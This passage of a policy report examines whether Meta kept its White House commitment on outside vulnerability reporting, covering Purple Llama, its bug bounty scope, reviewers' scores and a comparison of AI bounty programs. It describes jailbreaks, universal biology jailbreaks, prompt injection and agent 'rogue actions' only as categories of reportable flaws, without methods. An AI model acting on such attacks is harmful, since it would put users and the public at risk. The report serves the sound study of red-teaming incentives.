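Meta's launch post says the tools will "help address some risks outlined in the White House commitments" and lists three contributions: ways to measure cybersecurity risk, count insecure code suggestions, and make models less useful to attackers. The project's introduction, as copied by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, repeats this wording. Neither document mentions outside reporting. No known statement from Meta presents Purple Llama as fulfilling Commitment 4. Meta's October 2023 response to the British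 government discusses that commitment but predates the project.

The tools also fit neither of Commitment 4's two options, because they have no built-in way to send Meta a private report and using them earns no reward. A developer who runs Llama Guard on a private server can block harmful replies without Meta learning of them.

Meta still arguably deserves some credit, because a free, documented test makes it easier for outsiders to find weaknesses. Anyone can run CyberSecEval on a downloaded Llama model and publish the result without Meta's approval. Outsiders can also examine the test itself. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding prompts, calls CyberSecEval the longest-running suite of its kind, but notes that the first version did not include a statistic showing how consistently different raters judged the answers.

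But a fixed test mostly finds the kinds of failure its designers thought of. The 2023 version of CyberSecEval did not test for prompt injection, so a developer could have run all of it and learned nothing about the weakness Willison considered most important. Commitment 4 is meant to attract people who notice what such tests leave out. The Purple Llama tools, like open weights, make these people's work easier but do not reward them for reporting to Meta.

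The bounty doesn't clearly fill this gap. It covers Meta's open source software, so it might pay for a conventional security bug in LlamaFirewall's code. A prompt that Llama Guard wrongly labels "safe" would probably earn nothing, because Meta's security team has said ways around a model's safeguards don't qualify. If Meta offered a prize for finding such prompts, that would be the kind of contest named in Commitment 4.

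## How outside reviewers judged Meta

Outside reviewers mostly agree that Meta took some action to carry out Commitment 4 and that its bounty doesn't cover unsafe behavior. They disagree about how much that omission should count against Meta, largely because they interpret the commitment differently.

### The first reviews

In July 2024, a year after the announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment. All except Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming and watermarking, but she found less evidence of progress on outside reporting. Her main evidence was short answers the companies wrote about themselves, though she also consulted independent researchers.

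Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies for the website AI Lab Watch, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment. But he said their bounties excluded important safety concerns, such as jailbreaks and getting a model to help with misuse. He blamed the commitment's vague wording, under which even a bounty with many such exclusions "arguably complies with the commitment".

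This was one expert's opinion, but what he said about Meta has held up. Meta's security team was still refusing to pay for jailbreaks about 18 months later.

Meta replied to a different criticism in the same article, that it did not test whether its models could copy themselves. A spokesperson said Meta does test models for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Transformer reports no reply from Meta about the bounty.

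### How Wang and colleagues scored Meta

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed review. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies, the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

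The team counted only what companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it would therefore score zero. This is a serious limitation for commitments such as protecting model weights, where companies have good reasons for secrecy. It matters less for bounties because, as the researchers point out, a company that wants vulnerability reports has a strong incentive to advertise.

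Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7 percent, which tied it with Amazon for fifth place. The companies averaged 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent. On outside reporting, Meta scored 50 percent. The companies averaged 34.4 percent on that commitment, the second-lowest average among the eight commitments.

The score for outside reporting comes from two indicators: whether a company has established a bounty, contest or prize, and whether it has added AI systems to an existing bug bounty. Meta met the existing-bounty indicator because its program for privacy and security flaws includes its language models. It failed the new-bounty indicator because the researchers found no separate bounty, contest or prize.

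Even the point for an existing bounty required some evidence. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as a way of carrying out the commitment, but it got no credit because it hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta's published bounty scope explicitly includes its AI systems.

Wang and colleagues counted Meta's open safety tools as advancing AI safety research and credited them under a different commitment, on research into societal risks. They credited the public hacking exercise at DEF CON as external red-teaming. Neither the tools nor the exercise raised Meta's score for outside reporting.

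### Two requirements or two alternatives

The White House let companies choose between a new incentive and an existing bounty. Wang and colleagues scored companies on both. They describe each indicator as a verbatim excerpt from the commitments, but in their excerpt for the existing-bounty indicator, an ellipsis replaces the word "or".

Whether a company needs both routes or only one changes the results considerably. Three companies (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned both points, five earned one, and eight earned none, for a total of 11 out of 32, or 34.4 percent. If either route is enough, the eight companies with at least one point all score 100 percent, and the average rises to 50 percent. Meta's score for outside reporting rises from 50 to 100 percent. If the two indicators are combined into one, its overall score rises only slightly, from 20 out of 30 (67 percent) to 20 out of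 29 (69 percent).

Inflection's score shows the problem with requiring both a new bounty and an extension of an existing one. The company took one of the routes the White House offered by setting up a pilot bounty, which earned it the new-bounty point. It lost the other point because it "did not have an existing bug bounty" to extend.

There is still a good case for the stricter rubric. The commitment sets no threshold for compliance, so anyone who scores it has to choose one, and Wang and colleagues say that they tried to reflect the goals behind the wording. Their new-bounty indicator requires an incentive to disclose "model vulnerabilities and safety issues". A company can meet the existing-bounty indicator without such an incentive, by adding one more component of its flagship model to its program. If meeting either indicator is enough, Meta gets the same score as Anthropic, which was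 already running a bounty for jailbreaks, and the scores don't show whether companies pay for reports of unsafe behavior.

The new-bounty indicator mixes this question with whether the program is separate. Under the scoring criteria, "Company-wide bounty programs do not count". Read literally, that rule would deny Meta the point even if it began paying for jailbreaks through its existing bounty.

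A score of 100 percent is fairer for whether Meta did what the text of the commitment asked. The 50 percent score points to a real weakness, but for a partly irrelevant reason. A better test would be whether a company rewards outsiders who report unsafe behavior. Meta would fail that test for jailbreaks, though it could claim partial credit for training-data extraction.

### Whether other companies did better

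Reviewers also disagree about the companies that scored higher. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points, partly because it had "expanded their bug bounty to include model issues", but Transformer had reported that the bounty excluded issues with OpenAI's models. The two reviews had different cutoff dates, but the source Wang's team cites for the bounty is from 2023, before either review.

OpenAI's later account fits Transformer's version better. When OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026, it said the program would complement its existing security bounty and accept risks that did not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. This suggests that the security bounty did not generally cover such risks. If so, OpenAI deserved the same 50 percent as Meta at the end of 2024. Microsoft's full score is also doubtful, since Stein-Perlman had criticized its bounty for the same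 exclusions as Meta's.

By 2026 the differences between the companies were clearer. The table shows which problems with AI products each company pays people to report. It draws on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) and, for the Safety Bug Bounty, OpenAI's announcement. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of questions.

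| Program | What can earn a reward | Highest reward | Who can take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks on harmful biology questions; security flaws | $35,000 for a jailbreak | Private program |
| OpenAI, biology campaign (April to June 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on five biology questions | $25,000 | By invitation or application |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other harmful actions by AI agents; leaks of proprietary information | Not stated in the announcement | Public program, by application |
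| Google | AI vulnerabilities and abuse, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 | Open, with sanctions exceptions |
| Meta | Privacy and security flaws, including training-data extraction | $30,000 | Open |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, did not assess Microsoft. It found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, and it found one at xAI that explicitly excludes model behavior.

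Meta is not unusual in refusing jailbreak reports in its main public program. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty refuses them too, and its announcement suggests why. Many jailbreaks only make a model use rude language or repeat information anyone can find with a search engine. A company that paid for all of them would spend a lot on trivial reports.

But OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this problem by paying only for jailbreaks that would matter. In OpenAI's biology campaign, a researcher had to get past the safeguards on all five questions to win the full reward. The company could then judge success against a fixed standard instead of debating how serious each harmful reply was. Meta could run a similar contest alongside its existing bounty.

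OpenAI also requires a prompt injection to work at least half the time to qualify for its Safety Bug Bounty. Meta has published no comparable threshold for prompt smuggling, its closest category. Meta says it pays "based on maximum security impact found internally", which works well for a leaked password but gives little guidance about harmful text.

One clear advantage of Meta's program is that researchers can publish after Meta has had reasonable time to investigate. Researchers in Anthropic's program and OpenAI's biology campaign must sign nondisclosure agreements, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, model replies and findings. Other developers and the public may learn more from a modest flaw that is published than from a serious one that stays secret. However, secrecy is easy to defend for the most dangerous biological jailbreaks.

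### The 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute gave its expert panel evidence on six indicators of risk assessment, one of which was bounties. Meta received a D+ for risk assessment, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+. The panel graded areas rather than single indicators and used no fixed weights, so it is impossible to tell how much the bounty affected Meta's grade.

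The index is also inconsistent about Meta's bug bounty. Its summary lists "Bug bounties cover catastrophic risk factors" as one of Meta's strengths, but the evidence sheet that the experts used for grading describes the bounty as restricted to privacy or security issues. The evidence sheet is more credible because it matches Meta's own rules.

The sheet wrongly lists a public code repository, a developer site and an email address as ways to take part in the bounty. Bounty reports go through a separate form, and the listed channels closely resemble the unpaid ones that Meta set up for Llama 2. A panelist who relied on the sheet could have thought that Meta's paid program was easier to use for model problems than it is.

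### What researchers want from a reporting system

Whether outsiders look for flaws depends on more than money. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that companies' terms of service deter honest researchers by banning what they need to test. A rule against generating hate speech, for example, also stops someone from checking how easily a model produces it. Researchers worry about losing their accounts or being sued, so some choose safer, less important topics.

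The 23 authors drew on their own experience, informal conversations with colleagues and a comparison of seven companies' policies. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out people who were too worried to do the research. Wang and colleagues cite the paper to help explain the low scores for outside reporting. The two papers are not fully independent, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

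Longpre and colleagues propose that companies offer a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers. Under the technical one, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts and would offer a transparent appeal when it did. Both would cover research into any flaw in a system, including all harmful output that the company's usage policy forbids.

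Meta's bounty terms do well on legal protections, already offering all four in the paper's model text. Their weakness is that they cover only security research. OpenAI had the same limit until it read an early draft of the paper and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company should not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024 Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question, so a researcher who embarrassed the company would have had to trust it to be fair.

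The paper found that Meta disclosed neither how it enforced its usage policy nor any way to appeal an account suspension. This mattered less at the time because researchers could test Llama on their own computers, which the paper describes as a reason for Llama's popularity in safety research. The paper reports known suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but does not list Meta. The lack of disclosure matters more for Muse Spark, the flagship model in the 2026 index, because Meta did not release it with open weights.

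A company might reasonably fear that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that legal protection would depend on a person's conduct, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose it. This is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less so for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking repeatedly about weapons may have to act at once. Longpre and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance.

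The University of Michigan acts as an intermediary for researchers who want access to Meta's social media data, but Meta itself invites the research teams for its pilot on platform abuse. Meta says it wants to make it easier for academics to join its bounties. Longpre and colleagues warn that companies that choose their own testers can favor people who have connections or whose views they like.

A smaller difference is that the paper describes 90 days as the usual period for keeping a reported flaw confidential, while Meta doesn't specify a number of days. A fixed period would give researchers more certainty about when they can publish.

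### Whether the promise changed anything

None of these reviews establishes that Meta extended its bounty because of the White House. Bommasani and his coauthors also raise this question of cause in their scoring study.

All seven companies that signed in July 2023 earned at least one point for outside reporting. Of the nine that signed later, only Adobe did, although the September group had agreed to the same sentence about bounties. Across all the commitments, the July group averaged 69 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

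Alternatively, the first seven companies may have faced more public attention and felt more pressure to act. For Meta, the simpler explanation is more likely, given its long-running bounty and its own account of why it signed.

Meta could make its progress easier to assess by publishing a record of it. Wang and colleagues praise Anthropic for a webpage that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They would still want to check such a page, because they disagreed with some companies' claims about themselves. Meta, for example, claimed to have met the commitment on information sharing by publishing details of its models' capabilities and limitations, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure. To show that its commitment on outside reporting changed its bug bounty, Meta would also need to reveal what it had planned before July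 2023.
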